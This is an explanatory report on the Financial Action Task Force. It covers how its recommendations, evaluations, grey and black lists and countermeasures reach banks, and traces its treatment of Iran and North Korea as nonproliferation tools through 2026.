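# FATF countermeasures and proliferation-financing standards as nonproliferation tools

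## What the FATF is and how its calls reach banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It reviews how well countries apply those standards and publishes the names of countries that do badly. Officials use "proliferation financing" to mean providing money or financial services for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, though governments disagree about how much the term covers.

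The FATF's work is relevant to weapons programmes because they buy goods abroad. A state that wants foreign machine tools or electronics has to pay the seller, and unless it barters or carries cash, a bank has to agree to move the money. The bank's compliance staff, who check customers and payments against the rules, decide whether to do so.

### A body without a treaty

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, founded the FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989 out of concern about drug money. The founding text, one short paragraph on drugs in the summit's economic declaration, gave the task force the job of assessing existing cooperation against money laundering through banks. The legal scholar Sara De Vido recounts in Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015) that governments never concluded a treaty but kept renewing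 a temporary mandate, which they widened to terrorist financing and then to proliferation. Ministers made the mandate open-ended only in 2019.

Paragraph 48 of the FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) states that the document is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Member countries promise to implement the FATF's standards and undergo peer review, but the FATF cannot fine a country that breaks this promise or take it to court. De Vido nonetheless credits this "soft organization" with an effective compliance mechanism, because its non-binding recommendations have led members to change their laws.

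The FATF has 40 members, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). They are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. The United States, China, India and most large European economies are members, but Iran and North Korea are not. The members meet in a plenary at least three times a year, normally in February, June and October. They decide by consensus, so a determined minority can hold up a listing.

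Nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, apply the same standards to countries outside the FATF, and the network covers more than 200 jurisdictions. The regional bodies may attend the plenary and take part in drafting, but only full members make its decisions. Most countries are therefore expected to follow standards that other countries adopt. None of the 25 countries on the FATF's two public lists in February 2026 was a member, although the FATF has listed members before, including Türkiye and South Africa.

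Unlike the FATF, the UN Security Council can legally bind countries. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council determines that a situation threatens international peace, it can order measures short of force, including asset freezes and a break in economic relations. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out these decisions. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A veto leaves existing resolutions in force but stops the Council from adopting new ones, even if a weapons programme has changed. Governments can then use their own sanctions, and the FATF can make a request to every country at once. The FATF's mandate already includes helping countries apply the financial parts of the Council's nonproliferation resolutions and grading how well they do it. But it is an imperfect substitute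 for the Council because its requests are not binding and all five veto powers are also FATF members, although Russia is suspended.

### Recommendations, evaluations and lists

The FATF sets out its standards in forty Recommendations. Under these, governments should, among other things, make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and keep records, and collect reports of suspicious payments. Recommendation 7 covers the Security Council's asset freezes against people and firms involved in proliferation. The Recommendations are addressed to governments, not banks, so a bank has to act on them only when its country's legislature or regulator requires it to.

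To find out whether governments have done so, the FATF uses mutual evaluation, a peer review. Assessors from other countries, or sometimes from the International Monetary Fund, study a country's laws, visit, and question its officials and banks. They then award two sets of grades:

- **Technical compliance.** For each Recommendation, the assessors judge whether the country has the necessary laws and institutions. The grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant.
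- **Effectiveness.** For each of eleven Immediate Outcomes, they judge whether the system produces results. The grades are high, substantial, moderate and low.

A country with good laws can still do badly in practice, for instance if no bank has ever applied its freezing law. The FATF plenary discusses and adopts each evaluation report before publication. In June 2026 it adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye (FATF 2026). The current round of evaluations gives more weight to results than earlier rounds did, and a country may receive a list of key actions to complete within three years.

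Poor grades can lead to a public listing. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives the thresholds as they stood in 2024. Any one of several results sent a country to review, among them:

- a grade of partially compliant or non-compliant on three or more of Recommendations 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20;
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the eleven outcomes, with at least two of them low;
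- low effectiveness on six or more outcomes.

The six Recommendations in the first test cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism-related asset freezes, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions. They do not include Recommendation 7, which covers proliferation-related freezes, so a country could fail it outright without triggering a review if its other grades were good enough.

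A country that met one of the tests had a year to fix its deficiencies before the FATF began a formal review. The FATF gave priority to countries with large financial sectors, for example those with assets of $5 billion or more. That priority makes sense for a body whose job is to protect the financial system, but it suits nonproliferation less well, since a procurement agent may need only one careless bank in a small jurisdiction.

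The milder of the two lists is titled "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring", and bankers call it the grey list. Each country on it has agreed to an action plan with deadlines. The FATF removes a country once the country has completed its plan and an on-site visit has confirmed the progress. Twenty-two countries were on the grey list in February 2026. In June the FATF removed Algeria and Namibia and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

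The FATF's blacklist is formally called *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*. The June 2026 statement lists Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to apply enhanced due diligence to every country on the list and, in the most serious cases, countermeasures.

### Enhanced due diligence and countermeasures

Enhanced due diligence means closer checks on a customer or payment than the ordinary rules require. The bank asks where the money came from and why the customer is sending it, has a senior manager approve the relationship, and watches the account more closely. If the answers satisfy the bank, it goes ahead with the business.

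Countermeasures are restrictions that a government imposes on dealings with the listed country. Under Recommendation 19, every country should be able to impose them when the FATF calls for them, and also on its own initiative, in proportion to the risk. The FATF's interpretive note to the Recommendation gives nine examples. A government can:

- order its banks to carry out specific elements of enhanced due diligence;
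- require them to report transactions with the country, either systematically or in more detail;
- refuse to let banks from the country open branches, subsidiaries or representative offices;
- forbid its own banks to open branches or representative offices there;
- limit business relationships or transactions with the country or people in it;
- forbid its banks to rely on firms there to check customers on their behalf;
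- require its banks to review, amend or if necessary end correspondent relationships with banks there;
- step up supervision or audits of branches and subsidiaries of banks based there;
- demand stricter external audits of financial groups that have branches or subsidiaries there.

These are examples, and the note allows other measures of similar effect. A government that orders a few extra checks and one that bans nearly all transactions can both say they have answered the FATF's call. The first example is itself enhanced due diligence, except that the state prescribes it. A general call for countermeasures thus lets each government decide how severe to be, unless the FATF names the measures it wants, as it now does for Iran.

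The FATF asks for both enhanced due diligence and countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but for Myanmar, which is also on its blacklist, it has asked only for enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk. Myanmar agreed to an action plan in February 2020 and had left most of the work undone when the deadline passed in September 2021. The FATF moved it to the blacklist in October 2022. *Actions taken by FATF Members and Other Jurisdictions* (2026), from Hong Kong's Security Bureau, relays the FATF's warning in February 2026 that it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by June. By the end of October, the FATF had still not called for them.

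### Correspondent banking

Most banks cannot make payments in foreign currencies by themselves. They rely on correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account for another and makes payments on its behalf.

Suppose a trading firm in Kathmandu owes a German supplier $50,000. Its bank has no direct access to the American payment system, so it keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York. The Kathmandu bank deducts the equivalent in rupees from the firm's account and instructs the New York bank to make the payment. The New York bank takes $50,000 out of the Kathmandu bank's dollar account and credits the German bank, which credits the supplier. The three banks complete the payment by changing entries in their books, without sending cash across a border.

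The New York bank has never met the trading firm, so it depends on the Kathmandu bank to know its customers and on Nepal's supervisors to make sure that it does. A bad mutual evaluation gives the New York bank a reason to doubt both. It can ask more questions about each payment, raise its fees, or close the account. A bank that loses its last dollar correspondent can no longer make dollar payments for any of its customers, honest or not. This dependence explains why the Recommendation 19 countermeasures include measures on correspondent accounts, and why a listing can hurt a country even if its government ignores the FATF.

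### The statement of 30 October 2026

The FATF published its updated lists on October 30, 2026, the last day of its plenary. The blacklist did not change, and Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported in *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns* that the FATF asked countries to keep up their measures against Iran, including limits on transactions and business relationships and a ban on new correspondent relationships. The FATF also asked them to restrict new branches and subsidiaries of Iranian financial institutions, and to ensure that humanitarian aid, food, medicine and family remittances were handled appropriately.

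The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports on suspicious payments, passed the news on. In a notice that appeared the same day in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), it told American banks that they "should consider" the FATF's position when reviewing their policies and procedures. That wording is mild, and the strict prohibitions on American banks' dealings with Iran and North Korea come from US law, not from the FATF.

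The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both central bank and financial regulator, published its own *October 2026 FATF Statement* (2026) after the plenary. Hong Kong's Security Bureau circulates similar notices, and the city's estate agent regulator posts them for its licensees because anti-money-laundering rules also apply beyond banks. The Bureau's notice on the February 2026 statement is dated 7 May, twelve weeks after the plenary, while the Security Bureau's notice on the June statement (2026) came out after one week.

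Britain's money laundering regulations define a high-risk country by reference to the FATF's lists as they stand at any given time, and the Treasury tells firms to consult those lists directly. When the FATF adds a country to the blacklist, British firms must by law apply enhanced due diligence to customers there, without any further step by officials or vote in Parliament, even though the list itself creates no legal obligations. The European Commission instead maintains its own list of high-risk countries and amends it by regulation. It most recently did so through two regulations adopted in December 2025, as the lawyer Johannes Wirtz describes in *List of high-risk countries and jurisdictions for money laundering and terrorism financing*.

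The British duty to apply enhanced due diligence also covered the grey list until 30 June 2026, when Britain narrowed it to the blacklist, according to *Changes to the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Regulations 2026* (2026) by the accountants' institute ICAEW. The wider duty went further than the FATF's own position. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the June grey-list statement, says that the FATF does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-list countries. In *The Money Laundering Amendment Regulations 2026*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expects many firms, particularly large multinational ones, to keep applying extra checks to grey-list customers anyway.

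The last step in applying the FATF's calls takes place inside the bank. Compliance departments typically give every country a risk score and combine it with other facts about a customer, such as its line of business and the products it uses. If the total exceeds a certain level, the bank's procedures require enhanced due diligence or a refusal. Staff have to revise the country scores after each FATF plenary. *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026), Plenitude Consulting's note to financial firms, listed updating the scores for Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq among the actions to take.

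The October statement gave banks grounds to lower Monaco's risk score but no new reason to change Iran's, which at most banks could hardly go higher. The Democratic Republic of the Congo left the grey list on the same day, but the British Treasury had named it in February among the countries subject to UK financial sanctions, so a bank that counts sanctions separately may leave its score unchanged. Banks apply the same scores when the customer is another bank. After the June listing, a bank in Sarajevo with a dollar account in New York could expect a longer questionnaire from its correspondent, whatever the quality of its controls.

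## Iran on the blacklist, 2007 to 2026

Iran's poor risk score at banks goes back to October 2007, when the FATF first warned about the country in public. In its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement Regarding Iran* (2007), the FATF said that Iran had no comprehensive rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It asked the government to close the gaps urgently, including those that the International Monetary Fund had found in 2006. The UN Security Council had by then imposed two rounds of sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, but the FATF did not mention the programme.

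Over the next sixteen months the FATF raised its demands in steps. In February, FATF (2008) repeated the warning and urged all countries, not only members, to have their banks take the Iranian risk into account. In October, FATF (2008) asked governments to strengthen their preventive measures. It noted that Iran had taken some first steps against money laundering but had made no corresponding effort on terrorist financing. In February 2009, FATF (2009) called for countermeasures. It also told governments to prevent the use of correspondent accounts to evade the restrictions, and to weigh the risks before letting Iranian banks open branches.

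These statements also covered other countries. Uzbekistan had in effect repealed its anti-money-laundering rules by presidential decree, and throughout 2008 the FATF asked for much the same precautions against it as against Iran. In February 2009 the FATF left Uzbekistan at that level because the government had started work on new measures. Turkmenistan had no anti-money-laundering regime, yet the FATF only told banks to be aware of the risk and take appropriate measures. So weak laws alone did not bring countermeasures. In Iran's case, the FATF stressed the danger of terrorist financing.

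### The action plan of 2016

The countermeasures stayed in place for seven years, until the FATF suspended them on 24 June 2016, five months after Iran and six world powers began to carry out their nuclear deal. According to its *Public Statement* (2016), the FATF did so because Iran had adopted an action plan, given it high-level political backing and decided to seek technical assistance. The suspension was for twelve months, and the FATF promised to renew its call for countermeasures if Iran made too little progress. Iran remained on the list in the meantime, and the FATF still wanted banks to apply enhanced due diligence to Iranian business.

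The Atlantic Council, in *Iran Takes Steps to Satisfy Banking Watchdog*, saw the commitment as a good sign that Tehran would find the will to reform its banking laws. Iran did pass some of the laws, introducing a duty to declare cash in November 2017 and amending its terrorist-financing law in August 2018 and its anti-money-laundering law in January 2019. In June 2017, the FATF extended the suspension without giving a new end date (*Financial Action Task Force*, 2017), and it kept the suspension going after the plan's deadline passed in January 2018.

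By 2019 the argument had narrowed to two treaties. The UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime (the Palermo Convention) commits states to criminalise money laundering and to help each other's investigators. The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism commits them to criminalise the funding of terrorism. Iran's parliament had passed bills to join both, but neither bill was in force, and the FATF would consider only fully enacted legislation.

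The FATF's February *Public Statement* (2019) gave Iran until June to enact the remaining laws. Iran did not do so, and the FATF's June *Public Statement* (2019) asked countries to examine branches and subsidiaries of Iranian financial institutions more closely. The FATF's October *Public Statement* (2019) added closer reporting of financial transactions and stricter external audits of financial groups with branches or subsidiaries in Iran. (Later FATF statements date all three measures to October.) It also set a last deadline of February 2020. Iran missed that one too, and on 21 February 2020 the FATF completely lifted the suspension of countermeasures. It asked all countries to apply "effective" countermeasures and left the choice of further measures to them.

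Six items on the action plan were still open at that point. The FATF had dropped a seventh, about reporting attempted transactions linked to terrorist financing, since the previous October. Iran still had to:

1. criminalise terrorist financing adequately, which included removing an exemption for groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism";
2. identify and freeze terrorist assets, as Security Council resolutions require;
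3. set up customer checks that its authorities could enforce;
4. show that it was finding and punishing unlicensed money transfer businesses;
5. ratify and implement the two conventions, and clarify how far it could give legal help to other countries;
6. make sure that banks verify that wire transfers carry full details of the payer and the payee.

The FATF listed the same six in June 2026, with only the fifth reworded.

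### The exemption for armed groups

Items three, four and six require work that a finance ministry and a bank supervisor can do. The first item requires the Iranian state to outlaw part of its own foreign policy. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the government, links the wording of the exemption to Tehran's support for armed groups opposed to Israel, and names Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iraqi militias as groups that the West accuses of terrorism. Without the exemption, the law could make it a crime for Iranian officials to pay these groups.

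In March 2016 Iran's Guardian Council, which vets legislation, approved a law that criminalized financing a terrorist act. That August, in the Belfer Center's *Is Iran Getting a Pass at the Financial Action Task Force?*, Aaron Arnold pointed out that the law did not prevent Iran from funding Hezbollah. The FATF standard also covers funding a terrorist or terrorist group without any link to a specific attack, such as a monthly transfer for salaries.

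In principle Iran could delete the exemption and still deny that these groups are terrorists, since neither Hamas nor Hezbollah is on the UN's terrorism sanctions list. But the terrorist-financing convention defines the offence by the violence that the money pays for, and Article 6 rules out any political or ideological justification for it. In October 2026 the FATF also told Iran to change its primary legislation to remove "any possibility of exceptions", according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial supervisor. A ministerial regulation will therefore not be enough, and the government would have to get a new act past the institutions that held up the two conventions for years.

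### The dispute over the conventions

When Iran's parliament passes a bill, the Guardian Council checks it against Islamic law and the constitution. If the two bodies cannot agree, the Expediency Council decides. The supreme leader appoints its members, so once the convention bills reached it, neither parliament nor the president could settle the matter. The Expediency Council left the bills undecided for years while the FATF's deadlines passed.

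The government's case for joining is mainly economic. President Masoud Pezeshkian has argued repeatedly that unresolved financial restrictions damage the economy, Rudaw reports. Deputy minister Hadi Khani made a more tactical argument in Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*, before the vote on the terrorist-financing convention. He said the FATF had annulled the action plans of countries such as North Korea but had kept Iran's in place after it expired, so Iran still had a way back. He argued that the experts had finished their reviews long before and that further delay would give Iran's adversaries more room to apply pressure. He also complained that the FATF judged Iran by outdated versions of the Recommendations while grading other countries on their actual performance.

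Hardliners feared that the conventions would oblige Iran to reveal the channels through which it evades sanctions and pays its allies. Iran does have such channels. An October 2026 Reuters investigation, cited by Rudaw, found that at least $2 billion in military equipment had entered the country since January 2025 and that military agencies had used complex procurement networks to obtain it. The hardliners also doubted that Iran would get anything in return, because American sanctions would keep foreign banks away whatever the FATF decided. The government has no good answer to this, since better compliance could improve Iran's access to financial services but would not automatically lift any US sanctions.

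The Expediency Council eventually approved the Palermo convention in May 2025 and the terrorist financing convention that October, both on the condition that Iran apply them within its own constitution and domestic law. Iran reported the Palermo ratification to the FATF in September 2025 and updated the FATF on both conventions in January 2026.

The FATF found that Iran's reservations, which are declarations that exclude or limit some of a state's obligations under a treaty, were "overly broad". It also found that Iran's domestic compliance with the conventions fell short of FATF standards. The FATF's statements up to June 2026 do not say which reservations are too broad or how narrow they would have to be, so Iranian officials have to guess. The Expediency Council's condition is a clear problem, though, because if domestic law prevails over the convention and exempts money for certain armed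 groups, Iran has joined without accepting the part that mattered most to the FATF.

Two days after the FATF renewed the listing in February 2026, the Financial Intelligence Unit in Iran's economy ministry said it would keep trying to get the country off the blacklist. The unit blamed opponents inside Iran for "20 years of obstruction", according to Al Jazeera's *Iran seeks to get out of FATF blacklist amid domestic political divisions*.

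### From two named countermeasures to four

In June 2025, before either ratification had reached it, the FATF still called for effective countermeasures in general terms, naming no specific measures beyond the three from 2019. The passage on Iran described the threat as terrorist financing, and only the introduction to the whole list mentioned proliferation financing. The next four statements changed both the measures named and the threat described. February and June 2026 share a column here because their passages on Iran are identical.

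| | October 2025 | February and June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Latest report from Iran** | Ratification of the Palermo Convention | Ratification of both conventions | Work on various items of the action plan |
| **FATF's view of the reservations** | Overly broad (Palermo) | Overly broad (both) | Several overly broad (both) |
| **Progress on the plan** | Most of it not addressed | Most of it not addressed | Limited progress, but most of it not addressed |
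| **Named countermeasures** | Two, for financial institutions | Four, extended to virtual assets | Four |
| **Humanitarian payments** | No provision | Handle appropriately, according to risk | Handle appropriately |

The first two countermeasures date from October 2025, when the FATF applied them only to financial institutions. In February 2026 the FATF widened them to virtual asset service providers, which are businesses that exchange, transfer or hold cryptocurrency for others, and added two more. Governments should now:

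1. refuse to let Iranian financial institutions and virtual asset service providers open subsidiaries, branches or representative offices;
2. forbid their own institutions and providers to open branches or representative offices in Iran;
3. limit business relationships and transactions with Iran and people there, including transactions in virtual assets, according to the risk;
4. forbid new correspondent relationships with Iranian institutions and providers, and require a risk-based review of existing ones.

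The fourth measure, a ban on new correspondent relationships, goes beyond the examples in the FATF's interpretive note. The others leave governments considerable discretion. A government may refuse an Iranian bank's branch or "otherwise" take into account that the bank comes from a country with inadequate controls. Limits on transactions depend on each government's view of the risk, and existing correspondent relationships can continue after review. For North Korea, the FATF asks countries to terminate such relationships.

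The new measures made little difference to many banks. The European Union had restored its own sanctions on Iran in the autumn of 2025, and the JCFA, an Israeli think tank, argues that these sanctions and the FATF's listing together removed any doubt that Iran was too risky to deal with. If so, European banks would probably have avoided Iran without the new measures. The measures matter more in countries with no sanctions of their own, and for cryptocurrency businesses, which the earlier calls had not mentioned. They do not address trade that bypasses payment systems. In the Reuters investigation, 97 per cent of the arms transactions that the reporters reviewed had settled "without currency transfer".

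A smaller change of wording in October 2025 may matter more to Tehran. That June, the FATF had said that if Iran *ratified* the conventions in line with its standards, it would decide on next steps, including whether to suspend countermeasures. In October, after the first ratification, it said "as the FATF previously stated" that it would do so if Iran *ratified and implemented* them, although the June statement had not put it that way. The FATF can fairly reply that the fifth item of the action plan had always included implementation, and that a ratification stripped of its substance by reservations would never have been enough. But an Iranian opponent of the conventions could quote the two sentences side by side as proof that the FATF keeps changing its conditions.

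The FATF's October 2026 statement included its first positive finding on Iran in some time. Iran had developed a framework to receive foreign requests to freeze assets, which the FATF called limited progress on technical compliance. The praise was modest because the framework does not commit Iran to granting those requests. The FATF also found "fundamental deficiencies" and criticised both Iran's terrorist-financing offence and its asset-freezing regime. All four countermeasures stayed in force, according to the FinCEN notice reproduced by Newsroom America.

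### Technical or political

In October 2025, a month after UN sanctions on Iran returned through the snapback procedure, the FATF added proliferation financing to terrorist financing as a reason for its countermeasures against the country. It cited Security Council resolutions on Iran's failure to comply with its nuclear obligations and reminded all countries of their duty to address proliferation financing. It had previously justified Iran's listing on the grounds of money laundering and, above all, terrorist financing. Whether the listing was a nonproliferation measure all along depends on whether those were the real reasons.

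There are good reasons to doubt that the FATF's treatment of Iran was a political campaign. Iran's laws have the gaps that the FATF describes, and Iran's own Financial Intelligence Unit blames domestic opponents for the failure to get off the list. The FATF also gave Iran credit for the laws it passed, and it announced each of the 2019 measures one meeting in advance, along with what Iran could do to avoid it. Its conduct after the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 is particularly hard to explain as political. Washington reimposed its sanctions that year, but the FATF kept its countermeasures suspended in whole or in part for 21 months after the withdrawal. Restoring them required a consensus that included China and Russia, neither of which wanted to help the American pressure campaign.

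Those who see the listing as political can point to American interest in it. The U.S. Treasury (2008) welcomed the FATF's February 2008 statement as a clear message to governments and banks worldwide. In October, the Treasury counted four FATF warnings in a year in its *Treasury Statement on the Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on Iran* (2008). These statements show that Washington found the warnings useful, but not that it dictated them.

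The 2016 suspension of countermeasures is better evidence. The nuclear deal had promised Iran a return to the world's financial system, and countermeasures stood in the way. Arnold noted that the EU's sanctions relief already limited how far European governments could apply them. Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, objected that a suspension without real change risked politicising the FATF and sent a bad message to other high-risk countries. Arnold doubted that politics alone explained the decision, but conceded that Pakistan, with similar deficiencies, had gone through a mutual evaluation before it came off the high-risk list, and Iran had not. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Iran stayed on the list and obtained only a suspension, which the FATF could and later did reverse.

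The technical view explains the sequence of 2025 and 2026 least well. The FATF named two countermeasures after Iran ratified one convention, and four after it ratified the second. A body that looked only at Iranian law would have had reason to hold its measures steady, since the law had improved slightly or at worst stayed the same. The technical view does explain the new language of October 2025, because Recommendation 7 is based on Security Council resolutions and those on Iran had come back into force. It does not explain why the number of measures doubled in February 2026, when the UN sanctions had already been back for more than four months. In its February statement, the FATF cited "ongoing" terrorist-financing and proliferation-financing threats and the unfinished plan, but did not say what had become worse since October.

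Most likely, Iran is on the list because of its laws, while governments' wider worries about Iran, including its nuclear programme, affect how severe the measures are and when they change. The technical grounds are useful to those governments because FATF members, including China, would find it very hard to reach a consensus on Iran's nuclear intentions, whereas it is a fact that Iran exempts certain groups from its terrorist-financing law.

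Countermeasures that target a whole country also block payments that nobody has linked to weapons. A bank that refuses Iranian customers refuses pistachio exporters and hospitals as well as buyers of centrifuge parts. Some reforms in the action plan would also make weapons-related procurement harder, because purchasing agents benefit from unlicensed money changers and wire transfers that omit the payer's name. To that extent, the listing hinders proliferation, whatever its official grounds.

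The blacklist is much less suitable as a means of bargaining over the nuclear programme. None of the six open items concerns weapons, and even the item on frozen assets is about terrorists. On the terms that the FATF has published, Iran could complete its plan and qualify for removal from the blacklist without dismantling any centrifuges. It could also give up uranium enrichment and stay on the list because of its support for Hezbollah. Iranian negotiators therefore cannot count on a nuclear concession to end the listing, and Western negotiators cannot promise that it will, because the FATF's members decide as a group.

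## North Korea on the blacklist, 2011 to 2026

The FATF called for countermeasures against North Korea on 25 February 2011, two years after it did so for Iran. FATF (2011) asked all countries to have their banks give "special attention" to North Korean companies and financial institutions, and to apply "effective" countermeasures. It cited gaps in North Korea's rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Nuclear weapons were not mentioned, although the country had tested two by then and the Security Council had imposed sanctions after each test. FinCEN's *Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2011) passed the call on to American banks within a month.

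The present call is more specific. In October 2026, according to FIN-FSA, the FATF again asked every country to apply the UN's asset freezes and to:

- terminate correspondent relationships with North Korean banks;
- close any subsidiaries or branches of North Korean banks on its territory;
- limit business relationships and financial transactions with North Korean persons.

In its June 2026 statement, the FATF said it had continually repeated these demands since 2011, but the 2011 text contains none of them. In 2011, the FATF asked governments only to stop the use of correspondent accounts for evasion and to consider the risks before letting North Korean banks open branches. It adopted the stricter demands after the Security Council had ordered much the same measures.

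### How the FATF followed the Security Council

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2270 in March 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test. The United Nations reported that the American representative told the Council the resolution went further than any other sanctions regime in two decades. Paragraph 33 bars North Korean banks from having branches abroad and forbids other banks to keep correspondent relationships with them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2016/849* (2016) made these rules binding on EU banks and repeated the Security Council's 90-day deadline for closing existing branches and ending correspondent relationships.

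The FATF moved more slowly than the UN Security Council. In February 2016, it still justified its countermeasures by the risks of money laundering and terrorist financing (FATF 2016). In June it added proliferation financing and asked countries to apply the UN's asset freezes, but for a time it asked for less than international law required. It told countries only to "review" their relationships with North Korean banks, although the Council's deadline for ending correspondent relationships had passed three weeks earlier.

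Resolution 2321, adopted in November 2016, gave foreign banks 90 days to close their offices and accounts in North Korea, with an exception for the delivery of aid, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Strengthens Sanctions on Democratic Republic of Korea* (2016). The resolution also required governments to limit the number of bank accounts that North Korean diplomats hold.

| FATF demand today | Security Council orders of 2016 | What the FATF adds |
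|---|---|---|
| End correspondent relationships | The same, unless the sanctions committee approves in advance | No mention of an exception |
| Close branches and subsidiaries | The same, and representative offices too | Nothing |
| Limit dealings with North Korean persons | No general limit, but curbs on diplomats' accounts and on financial support for trade | Covers people and firms on no UN list |

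### What a call adds to an order

Two of the FATF's three demands thus repeat duties that countries already have under the UN Charter. Banks can also learn about these duties without the FATF. The Superintendency of Banks of Panama's *Circular 084 2016* (2016), for example, gave the country's banks the main financial paragraphs of Resolution 2270 and a link to the full text.

The FATF's main contribution is peer review. In its mutual evaluations, it sends assessors to question bank staff, which the Security Council does not do, although the Council can order a country to close a bank branch. Immediate Outcome 11 measures how well a country applies the Council's proliferation-related asset freezes. In the current round of evaluations, a country must also show that it has assessed its exposure to proliferation financing. The FATF said in June 2026 that it would monitor how countries apply both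 the freezes and its countermeasures against North Korea. Under the 2024 thresholds, a bad result on proliferation alone would not have put a country on the grey list, so the threat behind this monitoring is limited.

The FATF's repeated calls for action on North Korea matter because the Security Council adopted its last sanctions resolution on the country in December 2017. Compliance officers who joined a bank after that have never seen a new one. The FATF renews its call three times a year, and supervisors send it to banks each time. These reminders help only where the authorities want banks to comply. The Bank of Russia has posted the FATF's June 2026 call, including the part on North Korea, on its website, while other governments accuse Russia of helping North Korean banks.

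The listing also gives banks a reason to check more than customers' names. A bank can apply an asset freeze by comparing its customers with a list, but North Korea trades through front companies and joint ventures that appear on no list. The FATF therefore encourages enhanced due diligence on those who might make payments on North Korea's behalf. National law does not always require this. The British duty to apply enhanced due diligence covers a customer or counterparty established in a listed country, and HM Treasury explains that a person must live there, not merely have been born there. The rule therefore excludes a North Korean programmer living in China and a Hong Kong trading company with a North Korean buyer behind it. Banks need information to identify such connections themselves.

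### Quarantine

North Korea once seemed to have the same route off the blacklist as Iran. In July 2014 it announced that it had joined the Asia/Pacific Group, the FATF's regional body, as an observer, VOA reported. That October, FATF (2014) urged it to make a high-level political commitment to an action plan the two sides had developed. North Korea sent a letter committing itself to the plan. FATF (2015) acknowledged the letter in February but kept the countermeasures in place. In June, FATF's *High-risk and non-cooperative Jurisdictions* (2015) recorded further contacts.

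The FATF's June 2016 statement, which suspended the countermeasures against Iran, no longer mentioned the plan. Iran had passed a terrorist-financing law that spring, while North Korea had only offered a letter. But Iran had also just begun to carry out a nuclear deal, and North Korea had just tested a nuclear bomb, which probably affected how the FATF's members received their promises.

Today the FATF sets North Korea no deadline and lists no reforms for it to complete. The blacklist entry for Iran explains what could lead the FATF to suspend countermeasures, but the entry for North Korea does not. North Korean banks would gain almost nothing from removal from the blacklist, because Resolution 2270 would still forbid correspondent relationships and foreign branches until the Security Council changed those rules.

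The FATF therefore now uses the listing to persuade others to stay away from North Korea, and no longer to persuade North Korea to reform its banking laws. This explains why the measures are blunter than those against Iran. The FATF asks countries to handle humanitarian payments to Iran and Myanmar appropriately, but its passage on North Korea contains no such request. A bank that relies only on the FATF's text has no encouragement to process an aid agency's payment, even though the Security Council allowed for such payments.

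Cutting North Korea off from foreign banks can fail if a single bank is willing to deal with it, even if several thousand others refuse. It also does not reduce North Korea's desire for foreign money.

### New financial connections

Since February 2024 the FATF has warned that North Korea has increased its "connectivity with the international financial system". The FATF's June 2026 statement repeats the warning without naming a bank or a country. The clearest public example comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that reports on breaches of the UN sanctions. In its report *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), one member government describes rouble accounts at MRB Bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia that depends on Russia.

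According to that government, Russia set up the accounts in November 2023 so that North Korea could make payments through its Foreign Trade Bank and Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation. Both banks are on the UN's asset-freeze list. The arrangement avoids the usual checks because rouble payments do not pass through a dollar account in New York, where an American bank would see them, and Georgia's supervisors have no control over banks in South Ossetia. The accounts would breach both the ban on correspondent relationships in Resolution 2270 and the FATF's call. The MSMT does not name the government that supplied the information, but it cites a US Treasury announcement about the bank.

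North Korea's trade with Russia has grown enough to need some means of settlement. The Security Council allows North Korea to import 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, and the BBC counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October 2024, and estimated that the tankers took on more than a million barrels. Deliveries reported to the UN for that year came to about 60 per cent of the cap. The oil shipments do not prove that money moved, because North Korea was sending shells and ballistic missiles to Russia at the time and the two governments could have settled much of the account by barter.

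Wages are harder to pay by barter. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that workers abroad earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. At the end of that year, 15,000 to 30,000 of them were in Russia, where each generates an average of about $7,500 a year, or between $110 million and $225 million in total. If the general rate applies, the state takes 80 to 90 per cent of that. Workers may carry some of the money home as cash, but an employer with hundreds of workers would find it easier to use a bank account.

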